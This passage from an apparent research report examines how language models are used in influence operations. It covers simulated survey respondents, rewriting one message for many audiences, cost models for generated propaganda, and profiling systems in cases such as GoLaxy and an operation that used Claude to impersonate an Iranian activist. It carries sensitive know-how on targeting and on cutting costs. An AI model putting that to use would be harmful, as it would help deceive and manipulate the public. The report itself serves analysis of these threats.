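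Simulations do best at overall averages. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions* (2026) registered its predictions before a real survey took place. For 14 of 22 questions, the predicted average was within 0.10 of the real one on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulation also predicted which questions would divide groups, and in which direction, for three of the four group comparisons tested. It still made errors that would mislead a campaign. For example, it predicted that Black respondents would keep their windows open for less time than white respondents, but the real difference was small and in the opposite direction.

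More personal data improves simulations of people less than one might expect. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built a "digital twin" of each participant from that person's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked both new questions in 19 studies. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' answers correlated with their humans' at only 0.20 on average. They were no closer to the participants' real answers than those of simulated people described by 14 demographic facts, although the twins were somewhat better at ranking participants by score. The researchers roughly calculated that the twins' group averages were about as accurate as a poll of ten real people. The twins did worse on political questions and for people with strong political views, who are often the people an influence operation wants to reach. Switching to newer models, including GPT-5 and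 Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve the overall results.

### Exaggerated groups

Differences between segments matter more to a targeted campaign than averages or individuals do. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested how well four models reproduce these differences, using two large surveys, one of Americans and one covering 63 countries. They compared the models with a lookup that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. The table gives results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the Claude models tested, when it gave one answer per simulated person.

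| Measure | United States | 63 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals' answers predicted correctly by the model | 56% | 24% |
| Individuals' answers predicted correctly by the lookup table | 59% | 39% |
| Typical gap between segments, compared with the real gap | 2.3 times as large | 2.5 times as large |
| Cases where the model picked the wrong segment as most extreme | 50% | 72% |

The simulations greatly exaggerated some differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulations. An operator relying on this result would wrongly conclude that banks are a partisan issue. Across the 63 countries, people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether government should provide for everyone, but the simulated groups differed by 74.

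The typical figures probably overstate the problem. Chen, Zhu and Zheng simulated only about 100 people per question, while the real figures come from the full surveys. Small samples produce larger gaps by chance, and 100 people spread over dozens of countries means only a few per country. Picking the wrong segment also matters little when the real segments barely differ. But chance cannot explain the cases of banks and government provision. Sonnet 4.6 also stereotyped more than the smaller Claude model, so greater capability alone may not solve the problem.

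Simulated people also vary too little within each group. The twins' answers were less spread out than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. This goes together with stereotyping, because if every simulated conservative gives nearly the same answer, being conservative almost determines what they say. Using varied descriptions does not fully solve the lack of variety in answers. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models 200,000 invented personas and a standard political quiz. The answers covered at most 49% of the quiz's ideological range, and as little as 14% in the smallest models. The personas did not represent any real population, so this measures the models' flexibility and not their accuracy.

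The missing variety among simulated people keeps an operator from seeing the dissenters within a segment, who may be the easiest people to win over or the most likely to expose the campaign.

### Outside English-speaking countries

A simulated audience would be most useful to a foreign operation in places where it has no local staff, so the drop in accuracy from the American survey to the 63-country one matters. However, the second survey also had longer answer scales, which make an exact match harder. Asking the models what percentage of people would choose each answer, instead of how one person would reply, brought the overall distributions much closer to the real ones in both surveys.

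Single-country checks give similar results. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) summarises two. In Chile, simulated samples came close to a national survey on some questions but not on others. In Lithuania, the averages looked plausible, so an operator who checked only those would have missed that the pattern of answers across questions was distorted and the tendency to agree with statements had shifted.

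In *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, simulated versions of Serbian participants predicted the participants' reactions to social media posts with a score of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper argues that weak predictions could still be useful to someone who can make thousands of them for little money. This is true when the errors are random, because they cancel out in large numbers, but stereotyping skews predictions in the same direction, so adding more simulated people does not correct it.

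### Predicting what a message changes

A simulation that accurately predicts what a segment thinks may not accurately predict what would change its mind. Suppose a segment's support for a policy is 40 on a 100-point scale, and a message raises it to 42. A simulation that gives 41 both with and without the message is only one point off each time, but predicts no effect. Another that gives 50 without the message and 52 with it is ten points off each time, but correctly predicts the two-point increase.

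*Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models can predict effects. The researchers collected 70 American survey experiments with 469 measured effects and had GPT-4 simulate the participants. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects (0.85 in an earlier version of the study) and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human respondents. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were unpublished when the model's training data ended, so the model was not simply recalling results. The correlation was lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, but still comparable to that of expert forecasts.

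Harmful campaigns can use the same ability. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a 2026 commentary that Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. A model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose the most damaging ones from an existing set.

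Predicted effect sizes are much less reliable than rankings. According to Bickley, GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests* found that when GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, predicted clicks on news headlines, the simulated effects were only 39% of the real ones. Because the errors go in both directions, an operator cannot correct them by halving every prediction.

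Tailoring also requires knowing which messages work better on Republicans and which on Democrats, a difference statisticians call an interaction. A model can rank messages well for Republicans without predicting any such difference, if the same messages work on everybody. Bickley reports that GPT-4 did broadly well across demographic groups, but it could have done so without predicting the differences between them. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that correlations for these differences were low in the earlier version of the study, as they were for field experiments. *The AI interviewer* cites a similar pattern in a replication of 154 psychology experiments, where GPT-4 recovered 76% of main effects but 47% of interactions. Many interactions in psychology concern combinations of conditions rather than types of people, so the 47% figure is only indirect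 evidence about audience segments.

Checking a simulation against a real survey may not show an operator whether it can predict a message's effects. Li and Ji (2026) tested this in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, using an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 climate messages or none. Three small models simulated every participant. Their answers were nearly as close to the real ones as those of ordinary statistical models, but their errors in estimating the messages' effects were twice as large, at around 9 points out of 100. Across countries, realistic answers correlated only very weakly (0.10) with accurate estimates of the effects.

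When Li and Ji added the real answers of similar people to the prompts, the simulated answers became more realistic, but the predicted effects of the messages became less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. The models did worst at predicting actions, which in this experiment meant doing a tedious task to have trees planted. Among real people, belief in climate change and willingness to do the task were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.11). In the basic simulations of one model, GPT-4o mini, the correlation was 0.39, which overstates how closely agreeing with a cause is tied to working for it. Larger models might do better, and climate messages may not be typical, but the result undermines the most obvious way of checking a simulation, which is to compare its answers with those of real people.

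Another possible remedy is to train a model on a small real trial. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), the fine-tuned model's predicted effects largely reproduced those in the pilot data it was trained on. The model could help rank participants, but it did not supply the size of the effect.

Simulation can therefore help an operator discard weak drafts and find messages that are likely to work on a broad American public. There is little evidence that it can predict which messages will persuade one segment more than another, as microtargeting requires. An operator who already has access to a segment can get better evidence by publishing two versions and counting the responses, although clicks don't show whether anyone changed their mind. Researchers have tested simulation least on the publics for which it is most attractive, those the operator cannot yet reach or does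 not understand.

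## How one message is rewritten for many audiences and what that costs

After an operator has divided a population and chosen a message, each segment needs its own version. At the Internet Research Agency, this took a writer who knew the language and something about the audience. A language model can produce every version from one source text. It may have to make four kinds of change, which the table illustrates with an invented news item.

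| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None (source text) | The city council raised bus fares by 10% on Monday to pay for 40 electric buses. |
| Translation | Le conseil municipal a augmenté lundi de 10 % le prix du bus pour financer 40 bus électriques. |
| Local reference | Pensioners who take the number 6 to the market are paying 10% more from Monday. |
| Slant against the council | Working people are paying for the council's green vanity project. |
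| Slant in favour of the council | For a small rise in fares, our children will breathe cleaner air. |
| Lower reading level | The bus costs more now. The council wants new buses. |

The local version needs a fact missing from the source, that the number 6 goes to the market. The operator has to supply it, or the model may invent it. The simple version is easy to read but leaves out the 10% and the electric buses.

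### Translation

The IRA tweeted almost entirely in Russian and English. Some recent operations have used Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, to work in many more languages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes three run by Iranian state propaganda institutions: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, a provincial branch of the Islamic Propaganda Office, and the Bina Cultural Observatory. Their staff turned government intelligence bulletins into propaganda in Farsi, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English, and planned to expand to 20 languages.

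A plan for 20 languages does not show that the campaign reached readers in all of them. Anthropic rated the Iranian activity Category Three on the Breakout Scale because sympathetic channels on several platforms passed the content on. One of those platforms was Eitaa, an Iranian messaging service with a Persian-speaking audience, where a campaign in Malay or Spanish would find few readers.

LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, published in about 20 languages. Anthropic traced about 70 websites to the agency, all posing as independent local newsrooms, along with 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 fake accounts that commented on the stories. The sites published at least 8,913 articles for audiences on six continents. This is strong evidence that a single agency can cover many language groups, since LKM addressed more of them than the Internet Research Agency appears to have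 done with hundreds of staff. It does not show that many people read the articles, and Anthropic put the network in Category Two because its content did not spread beyond its own sites and accounts.

The quality of such text depends on the language and even more on the model. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (Macko, 2026) tested 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models wrote 17,280 texts in ten languages, supporting or opposing six false stories about politics and health. Three other AI models scored the quality of each text's content from 0 to 1. The average was 0.96 in English, 0.72 in German and 0.47 in Estonian. About a quarter of the texts meant to be in Slovak failed a language check.

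Weak models account for much of that gap. The smallest Llama model, from Meta, averaged 0.18 over all ten languages, while the newest large one averaged 0.93 and Google's Gemma-3-27B averaged 0.96. Gemma must therefore have scored at least 0.6 in every language, and a score that low in one would have required perfect scores in the other nine. An operator who chose the best free model would have seen a much smaller drop outside English than the overall averages suggest. But AI judges may be less reliable in Estonian than in English.

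Most of Macko's languages are also national languages of European Union members and have plenty of text online. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, which tested models in 30 languages, reports that results varied substantially across languages and tasks.

### Local reference

Influence operations can take local detail directly from the local press. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They asked in Chinese for comments in English, then posted them while posing as Americans from various backgrounds. They claimed that AI data centres were raising ordinary families' electricity bills.

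For one set of comic strips, they used a regional newspaper's report on a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power stations to be available in future. The accompanying comments blamed data centres for the rising auction prices and argued that households would pay for them. Accounts on X posted this material alongside links to genuine news stories.

The IRA had sent two employees through nine American states to gather this sort of knowledge. The Chinese operators could take a real local worry from a newspaper and have a model put it into English. But some of their hashtags didn't suit the people they were impersonating. An angry householder would be unlikely to write #capacityauction, and #datacentersuccess sounds like praise. The same report covers a second Chinese-origin campaign, about tariffs and technology. That campaign also produced content in Italian, Japanese and, for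 Taiwan, Traditional Chinese. OpenAI saw little engagement with either campaign and gave a rating of Category One.

Models make more mistakes when they have to supply the local detail themselves. In *Multilingual in Name Only?*, Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and two Chinese models, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1, for 93 Urdu stories set in Pakistan, and native speakers marked the errors. All three models made grammatical mistakes. GPT-5.1 had a rickshaw driver mention a "gas station", where Pakistanis say "petrol pump". DeepSeek-3.1 called a mother's mother by the Urdu word for a father's mother (English uses "grandmother" for both), and it sometimes drifted into Punjabi. Adding examples to the prompt did not fix most of the cultural errors.

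These stories averaged about 1,600 words, which left far more room for mistakes than a two-line comment would. The researchers generated them in November 2025, and newer models may do better. Still, Urdu was one of the six languages in the Iranian operations, and an operator who cannot read it would not notice an error such as the wrong grandmother.

### Slant

LKM Company's network regularly rewrote the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. It also added political angles to stories that had none, and moved stories into unrelated regions without their original context. Many of the originals were articles by real journalists. The network mainly targeted the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anthropic found no consistent ideology, which suggests the agency wrote whatever its clients paid for. An election-manipulation platform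 aimed at Malaysia rewrote genuine news in a similar way.

The IRA had also argued both sides, but its staff had to write each version. LKM Company automated the work, sometimes with little variation. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes, with only the tone adjusted for each region. The audiences were also broad, mostly nations and political camps. The network is therefore much weaker evidence that an operation can tailor messages to narrow groups than that it can reach many groups.

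Models don't always take the side a user asks for. In Macko's experiment, half the texts were supposed to argue against a false story, but about as many of these agreed with the story as disagreed with it. Some of the newer models, including Gemma-3 and Qwen3, tended to agree with the false stories whichever side they were supposed to take. Macko suspects that the prompts caused this by describing each story in terms that favoured it. Better wording might solve the problem, but an operator who publishes opposite versions on dozens of sites would need a way to find the articles that argue for the wrong side.

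### Reading level

One person in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh used Claude to invent Bengali news stories supporting the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising. The stories were meant for rural supporters with limited literacy. According to Anthropic, the operator wanted them to be "hot and aggressive" and simply written "so even village people understand".

The operator's software requested 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 descriptions of pictures for another AI tool to draw in each batch. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 picture descriptions, or about 100 batches. Other software turned the text into audio and video for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels across these platforms.

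This is a clear case of tailoring to a trait other than nationality or politics, although "village people" is still a very large segment. One person also did work that would once have needed writers, a voice artist and a video editor. The operator's instructions show only the intention, so it is unknown whether villagers believed the stories or understood them better than ordinary news.

### A propaganda site before and after it adopted a model

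Investigators can rarely tell what an operation that uses AI would have produced without it. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) found a case that allows a comparison. DC Weekly, a website linked to Russia, posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles almost word for word from a few partisan sites, mainly the Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September, they began using a language model to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media.

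The switch is easy to date because the published text sometimes included notes generated by the model. One named OpenAI's GPT-3 as the author. Another said the article "favors Republicans and Trump while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light". The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and compared those published before and after the switch.

After the site switched from copying and pasting articles to rewriting them with a model, its daily output rose to 2.4 times the earlier level. The researchers used the site's busier months as the baseline, because output had dropped in the two months before the switch and including them would have exaggerated the increase. The model more likely raised output by increasing the supply of usable stories than by saving time, since copying and pasting already took hardly any. The operators had needed articles that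 already had the right slant, but with the model they could add the slant to a neutral article or translate one from Russian. Leaked notes show that the model also scored articles for importance, which probably helped the operators choose what to publish.

Wack and colleagues also report that the range of topics grew. They used software that estimates what share of each article belongs to each of 28 topics, and then calculated the article's entropy:

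H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of topic i. An article about a single topic has an entropy of 0, and the figure rises as an article spreads over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But because the researchers averaged over individual articles, this measures how mixed each article was, not how varied the site was. A site with one article each on football, tax and cooking would still score 0. The wider choice of sources is better evidence of breadth. The mix of subjects also changed, with more articles about guns and crime even after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

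To test persuasiveness, researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Articles from both periods clearly increased agreement with their main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods.

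GPT-3 was already an old model in 2023, so current models should easily match this result. The comparison was also demanding, because the earlier articles came from professional partisan outlets rather than propagandists writing in a foreign language. But 20 articles on one subject are a small sample, and the survey could have missed a modest loss of persuasiveness. The site also addressed only one national audience, so the study tests mass rewriting but not whether a model can write equally well for many audiences.

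### A cost model

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, compared staff who write every post with staff who review a model's drafts. If writers earn w dollars an hour and produce L posts an hour, each handwritten post costs w / L. Suppose that reviewing a draft is α times as fast as writing a post, that generating a draft costs c, and that a share p of the drafts are usable. Each usable post from the model then costs

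(w / (αL) + c) / p

Dividing by p accounts for the drafts that staff reject, which the operator also pays for. Since c is very small, the model is cheaper roughly whenever α is greater than 1/p. If reviewing is four times as fast as writing, for example, the operator breaks even when one draft in four is usable.

Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, from press reports about Russian operations. The range for α, which is how many times faster a person can review an AI draft than write a post, was 2 to 10. It came from studies of programmers using AI, because nobody had measured it for propaganda. On average across these ranges, using AI would break even if 25% of its drafts were usable. If 75% were usable, an operator would save about $3 million on 10 million posts, although the plausible range is $430,000 to $9.4 million.

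An operator who wants 30 messages for each of 50 segments in each of 20 languages needs 30,000 texts. At the IRA's 2016 rate of roughly 1,000 pieces a week, this would have taken about seven months. This example assumes that each text is 500 tokens long, or about 375 English words, and that staff earn $5 an hour and write each text in ten minutes. Tokens are the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. Ten minutes is fast for a text of that length, so the example favors human writers.

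The 30,000 texts contain 15 million tokens. Mid-priced models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol cost $10 per million tokens of output, according to Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*, so generating the texts costs $150.

| Method | Hours of human work | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff write everything | 5,000 | $25,000 |
| Model writes, nobody checks | 0 | $150 |
| Model writes, one-minute check, all drafts usable | 500 | $2,650 |
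| Model writes, one-minute check, three-quarters usable | 667 | $3,533 |
| Model writes, five-minute check, all drafts usable | 2,500 | $12,650 |
| Model writes, five-minute check, half usable | 5,000 | $25,300 |

If a person spends one minute checking each text, human labor accounts for 94% of the cost. One minute is the most optimistic figure in Musser's range, since it makes checking ten times as fast as writing. At the pessimistic end, where each check takes five minutes and half the drafts are unusable, the operator saves nothing.

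The price of the model makes little difference if people check the texts. The cheapest current Claude model would generate all 30,000 for $7.50. Using Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which cost four times as much as the mid-priced models, would bring the total to $600. Gemini 4 Carbon would cost $300 at $20 per million tokens, the doubled price that Google scheduled for 1 December 2026, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Instructions and source texts would add only $60 at the mid-range price if they took up 1,000 tokens per text. Even at the $60 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-4 in 2023, generation would have cost $900, much less than the $2,500 for checking.

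### Who checks 20 languages

Each language needs a checker who can read it, so the single checking job in the table is really 20 jobs. Each checker would have 1,500 texts, or 25 hours of work at a minute a text. If finding and briefing each one cost $200 in staff time, this would add $4,000, more than the cost of the checking itself. Checkers in richer countries would also want more than $5 an hour. Each extra person also adds to the risk of a leak. Much of what the public knows about the IRA's working conditions came from former employees.

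Choosing what to write for each segment also takes work. An analyst who spent an hour on each of the 1,000 combinations of language and segment would cost $5,000, twice as much as the checking. The operator could leave this to a model as well, but might get the stereotyped audience descriptions that simulated respondents tend to produce.

Checking a sample is much cheaper. Reading 5% of the texts would take 75 hours at three minutes each, or 25 hours at the one-minute rate, which costs $125. This would probably reveal a model that keeps answering in the wrong language, but it would miss most scattered errors, such as one wrong word for a grandmother.

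Another option is to have a second model do the checking, which would cost about $30 to read all 15 million tokens at the mid-range input price. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) offers some support for this. It found that on some tasks, models agreed with human checkers of translations as closely as the humans agreed with each other. But human checkers agreed much less often in languages with little text online, so a model's agreement with them in those languages is weaker evidence that it checks well. A model that writes "gas station" for a Pakistani audience may also fail to flag the phrase as a mistake.

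Text is only part of an operation's budget. If LKM Company's 8,913 articles averaged 1,000 tokens, generating them at $10 per million would cost about $90. The agency also had to register and run about 70 websites and more than 300 social media accounts. Musser leaves these costs out of the model and notes that maintaining accounts is often more expensive than writing for them.

### Whether greater volume means lower quality

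In *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the network-analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) argue that AI has made influence operations faster and larger without making them good. They reviewed well-documented operations and found poor grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and websites built from generic templates. CopyCop, a Russia-linked network, set up more than 200 websites in 2025 and published in languages including Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. It sometimes left its AI prompts in the articles. Falsos Amigos, a network probably based in China, republished Chinese state television's stories in several languages but left the broadcaster's logo on some pictures.

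Most of these faults come from a lack of checking. Anyone who looked at a page for a minute would have seen a stray prompt or a broadcaster's logo. The operators had evidently decided that checking was not worth the time, or had not thought about it. DC Weekly made the same kind of mistake, and its articles were still about as persuasive as the ones it had copied before.

The two studies also measured different things. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy looked across whole networks, where repetition is obvious, while Wack and colleagues asked people about a single article. A reader who sees one story on one site can't tell that almost the same headline appeared on several others, so a campaign that investigators find crude can still seem ordinary to its audience.

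Much of the output may not need to be good. Wack and colleagues think most of DC Weekly's articles were there to make the site look like a real newspaper, so that a little over a dozen carefully invented stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine, would seem credible. The IRA's non-political posts had served a similar purpose. With a model, staff can produce this background material with little effort and spend their time on the few stories that matter.

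Known operations are also a biased sample. An operation that leaves AI prompts in its articles is easier to catch than one that edits them out, so the published cases probably make AI-assisted propaganda look lower in quality than it is. The size of this bias can't be known because nobody can count the operations that went unnoticed.

Nothing in the cost model implies that volume must reduce quality. An operator with a $25,000 budget for human writers could instead generate the same 30,000 texts with AI and pay for almost ten minutes of editing on each, about as long as a writer would have taken to write it from scratch. Alternatively, the same money would pay for 5 million unchecked texts. Most of the operations that Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe seem to have been closer to this second approach.

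## Profiling and targeting systems found in real operations

A model can write thousands of versions of a message for a few hundred dollars, but an operator still has to decide who gets which version. Many operators make this choice crudely. LKM Company, for example, divided its readers mostly by country and political camp.

A few operators have built software specifically to select people by trait. This section covers a Chinese company whose internal files leaked and three operations that Anthropic found among users of its model Claude. The leaked files include pitches, in which companies tend to exaggerate. Anthropic could see what its users typed and uploaded but could not follow the material after it left Claude.

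### GoLaxy's data

GoLaxy is a Beijing technology company that grew out of the Institute of Computing Technology at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes it as one of many Chinese firms that monitor online opinion for government offices, hospitals, courts and universities. These clients want to catch criticism before it spreads, and some firms help them post comments to steer the discussion. Most of this work is domestic, and foreign audiences are a newer market.

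In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to Chinese PDFs that appeared to be 399 pages of GoLaxy's internal documents, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. Goldstein and Benson later made them public through a Vanderbilt archive in *The GoLaxy Documents*. An employee angry about pay and conditions seems to have leaked them, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Most of the documents are undated, and most of the dated ones come from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

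The most detailed data concern Taiwan. Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, analysed the files, and The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises its findings. GoLaxy's database held about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person in Taiwan, but detailed profiles of only 170 politicians. Each profile gave the politician's party, career, birthplace, home, education and religion, with a short biography. The database also covered 75 political parties, 1,478 companies, more than 13,000 religious organisations and nearly 24,000 civic associations. It recorded each party's attitude towards China, and users could search for politicians leading anti-China campaigns in a particular place.

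The Taipei Times (2026), reporting on the same analysis, adds that GoLaxy had marked about 5,000 social media accounts as targets. In another project, the company aimed to collect at least 50,000 news articles about Taiwan and sort the people in them into four groups of at least 1,000 each: hardliners, friends, swing figures and neutrals. These groups are coarse, but they reflect people's attitudes to China, which are probably what a Chinese operation most needs to know.

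What GoLaxy held on Americans is less clear. Goldstein and Benson's essay *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), in The Salt Lake Tribune, gives the total as at least 117 members of Congress and over 2,000 other political figures and thought leaders. The New York Times describes the 117 as current and former members, and all the representatives named in the documents were Republicans. The Online Citizen instead reports data on every member of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023 and had 535 voting seats. The matching number suggests that someone confused the name of a Congress with a count of people. The documents don't show how detailed the profiles were, so some may have been little more than a name and a photograph.

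### From profile to message

GoLaxy called its product the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. In pitch materials apparently written for leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, it described a four-stage process. The software first collects posts and news and tracks which arguments are gaining support. It then identifies influential people in the debate, drafts text in styles that suit the chosen audience, and coordinates hundreds of fake accounts to publish it.

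Goldstein and Benson read the documents as describing a more personal approach, in which the system builds a profile of a person's values, beliefs, emotional tendencies and vulnerabilities, and a fake persona then engages that person in what looks like an ordinary conversation. Goldstein told The Record that ten years ago he would group people using 10 or 20 variables, and that this was considered good enough. A persona designed for one person would be much more granular. Goldstein and Benson acknowledge in their essay that the documents contain no specific examples of these conversations.

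GoLaxy's 2020 campaign in Hong Kong had the clearest selection process. When China imposed a national security law there, the company reportedly started with 180,000 Twitter accounts and narrowed them to about 3,000 key participants, including more than 100 opinion leaders. According to Goldstein and Benson, its fake profiles then "corrected" people who were spreading what the company considered misconceptions. An operator could do that with a single set of talking points, so the campaign is evidence that GoLaxy selected its targets, but not that it tailored messages to them.

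The Hong Kong campaign took place more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. GoLaxy's public platform now uses DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that came out in January 2025, so GoLaxy could not have used that model in the campaign.

In Taiwan, GoLaxy tracked 634,448 items of online content in one week before the January 2024 elections. In December 2023 it recommended messages that could exploit divisions in Taiwanese opinion. According to The New York Times, it is unclear whether the company used GoPro to generate and distribute such messages automatically. GoLaxy also wanted at least 100 virtual characters that could talk to target audiences in Mandarin, Hoklo (also called Taiwanese) and English. The Online Citizen describes these characters as planned, but the Taipei Times reports that the company had created them.

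The data may also have been weakest for the most useful platform. The documents mention four million posts from X but only 10,000 from Facebook, which is much more popular in Taiwan.

### GoLaxy's denial and the evidence of use

GoLaxy denied building a bot network or psychological profiling tools. It also denied working on Hong Kong or on any election, and said it had not specifically collected data on American officials. But the company began removing references to its national security work from its website after The New York Times contacted it. The deletions make its denials less credible, but they don't show that the product worked.

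Axios covered the leak in August 2025 in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* but could not independently verify the documents. Doublethink Lab has since identified four social media accounts that it is confident GoLaxy ran, partly because the company's engineers had followed or befriended two of them. That is far fewer than the hundreds in the pitch. Ohlberg notes that the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage and did not yet appear to be part of sophisticated campaigns. The documents also suggest that GoLaxy was short of money and had trouble creating personas on Facebook.

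Taiwanese officials believe GoLaxy has gone further. One told the Taipei Times (2025) that the company's results had been put into practice through disinformation and deepfakes in the 2024 elections. But the official also cited Vanderbilt's study, so this may not be independent confirmation.

Taiwan's National Security Bureau, its main intelligence agency, may have its own sources. In January 2026 it reported that Chinese state bodies employ technology companies to collect data on Taiwanese politicians and opinion leaders, including their personal connections and positions on China, and that the companies use this data for targeted propaganda (Taipei Times, 2026). *China Employs ‘Government-Civilian Partnership’ in Cognitive Warfare Targeting Taiwan, Report Says* (Fang, 2026) adds that the bureau named GoLaxy as one of these companies. Fang's article appeared in an outlet owned by Epoch Media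 Group, which is strongly hostile to the Chinese government. Neither article gives an example of a message matched to someone's profile.

There is good evidence that GoLaxy collected and sorted data on thousands of people, and it probably ran some fake accounts. It is unknown whether anyone in Taiwan or Hong Kong ever received a message based on their own profile. There is no sign that any American did, since former US officials said the government had seen no evidence of GoLaxy running influence operations in the United States.

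### A map of Malaysian voters

A platform aimed at Malaysia worked mainly with places, whereas GoLaxy's files include individuals. Anthropic linked the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it as a "military-grade" system for political operations. The operators used Claude to build software that combined census and electoral data with millions of voter records. It profiled voters in each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies and targeted divisions over race, religion and royalty, which are among the most sensitive subjects in the country's politics.

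The census records race and religion but not opinions of Malaysia's royal families, so royalty was probably a theme for messages rather than a trait the operators had measured. They may have used race and religion to guess where that theme would matter.

Every voter belongs to a constituency, so a system like this can cover the whole electorate without inferring anything about individuals. But the segments are very large. Malaysia had about 21 million registered voters at its 2022 election, or roughly 95,000 per constituency on average. Constituency figures are also averages, so they are least useful where the population is mixed. Voter records name individuals and could have supported finer targeting, but Anthropic describes the work as done by constituency.

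The platform also ran about 1,000 fake X accounts and a news site called Malaysia Pulse, which rewrote other outlets' articles under invented bylines. Its operators produced dossiers containing false allegations against an opposition politician and several civil-society organisations. Much of this activity had little need for a map of voters. For example, the operators once requested a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Such views could make a politician look popular to visitors from any constituency.

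Anthropic found no evidence that the material had spread into authentic communities and rated the campaign Category Two on the Breakout Scale. The operators' dashboard recorded millions of likes and views for one senior official, but the fake accounts had generated them and Anthropic could not verify the figures. The operators also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. There is good evidence that the company built a targeting system and ran fake accounts, but Anthropic reports no case in which the operators wrote a message for one constituency and showed it to voters there.

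### Files on people inside Iran

Another operation started with what individuals had written. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, and to its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. At least four of the people running the operation worked for the council's official media outlets. Anthropic thinks the group's leadership probably assigned the work, but could not confirm this.

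The operators collected material from more than 500 social media channels and built profiles of people inside Iran, whom they grouped by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. Five traits can produce very narrow segments. For example, ten cities, four age bands, five kinds of occupation, three political camps and a yes-or-no record of arrest give 10 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 1,200 combinations. If the operators had profiled 10,000 people, the average combination would contain about eight. Anthropic does not say how many people the operators profiled or how many groups they used, so the real segments may have been much larger.

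The operators used 51,944 archived messages to compile psychological files on a few dozen people. They had obtained the messages by impersonating a real activist in Telegram conversations. Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's posts to learn his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

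Such conversations can reveal things that people would never post publicly, especially in a country where political speech can lead to arrest. They also provide a lot of text. If the operators compiled files on 50 people, they had about 1,000 messages per person on average, counting both sides of the conversation. By comparison, Lee and colleagues used at most 100 Reddit comments per person to infer political affiliation.

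This is the best evidence among the four operations that a profiling system reached the people it profiled, but it is unclear how much the profiles changed what those people read. Anthropic found that the operators adjusted Instagram posts for different audiences, and thinks they probably grouped people to tailor messages to them. But in the only mailing whose recipients Anthropic counted, the operators sent the same fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

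Anthropic also rated this operation Category Two, because its material circulated through the group's own media and supporting accounts. The rating is of little use for judging the Telegram conversations, which were private and did not need to spread.

### Politicians and journalists chosen by name

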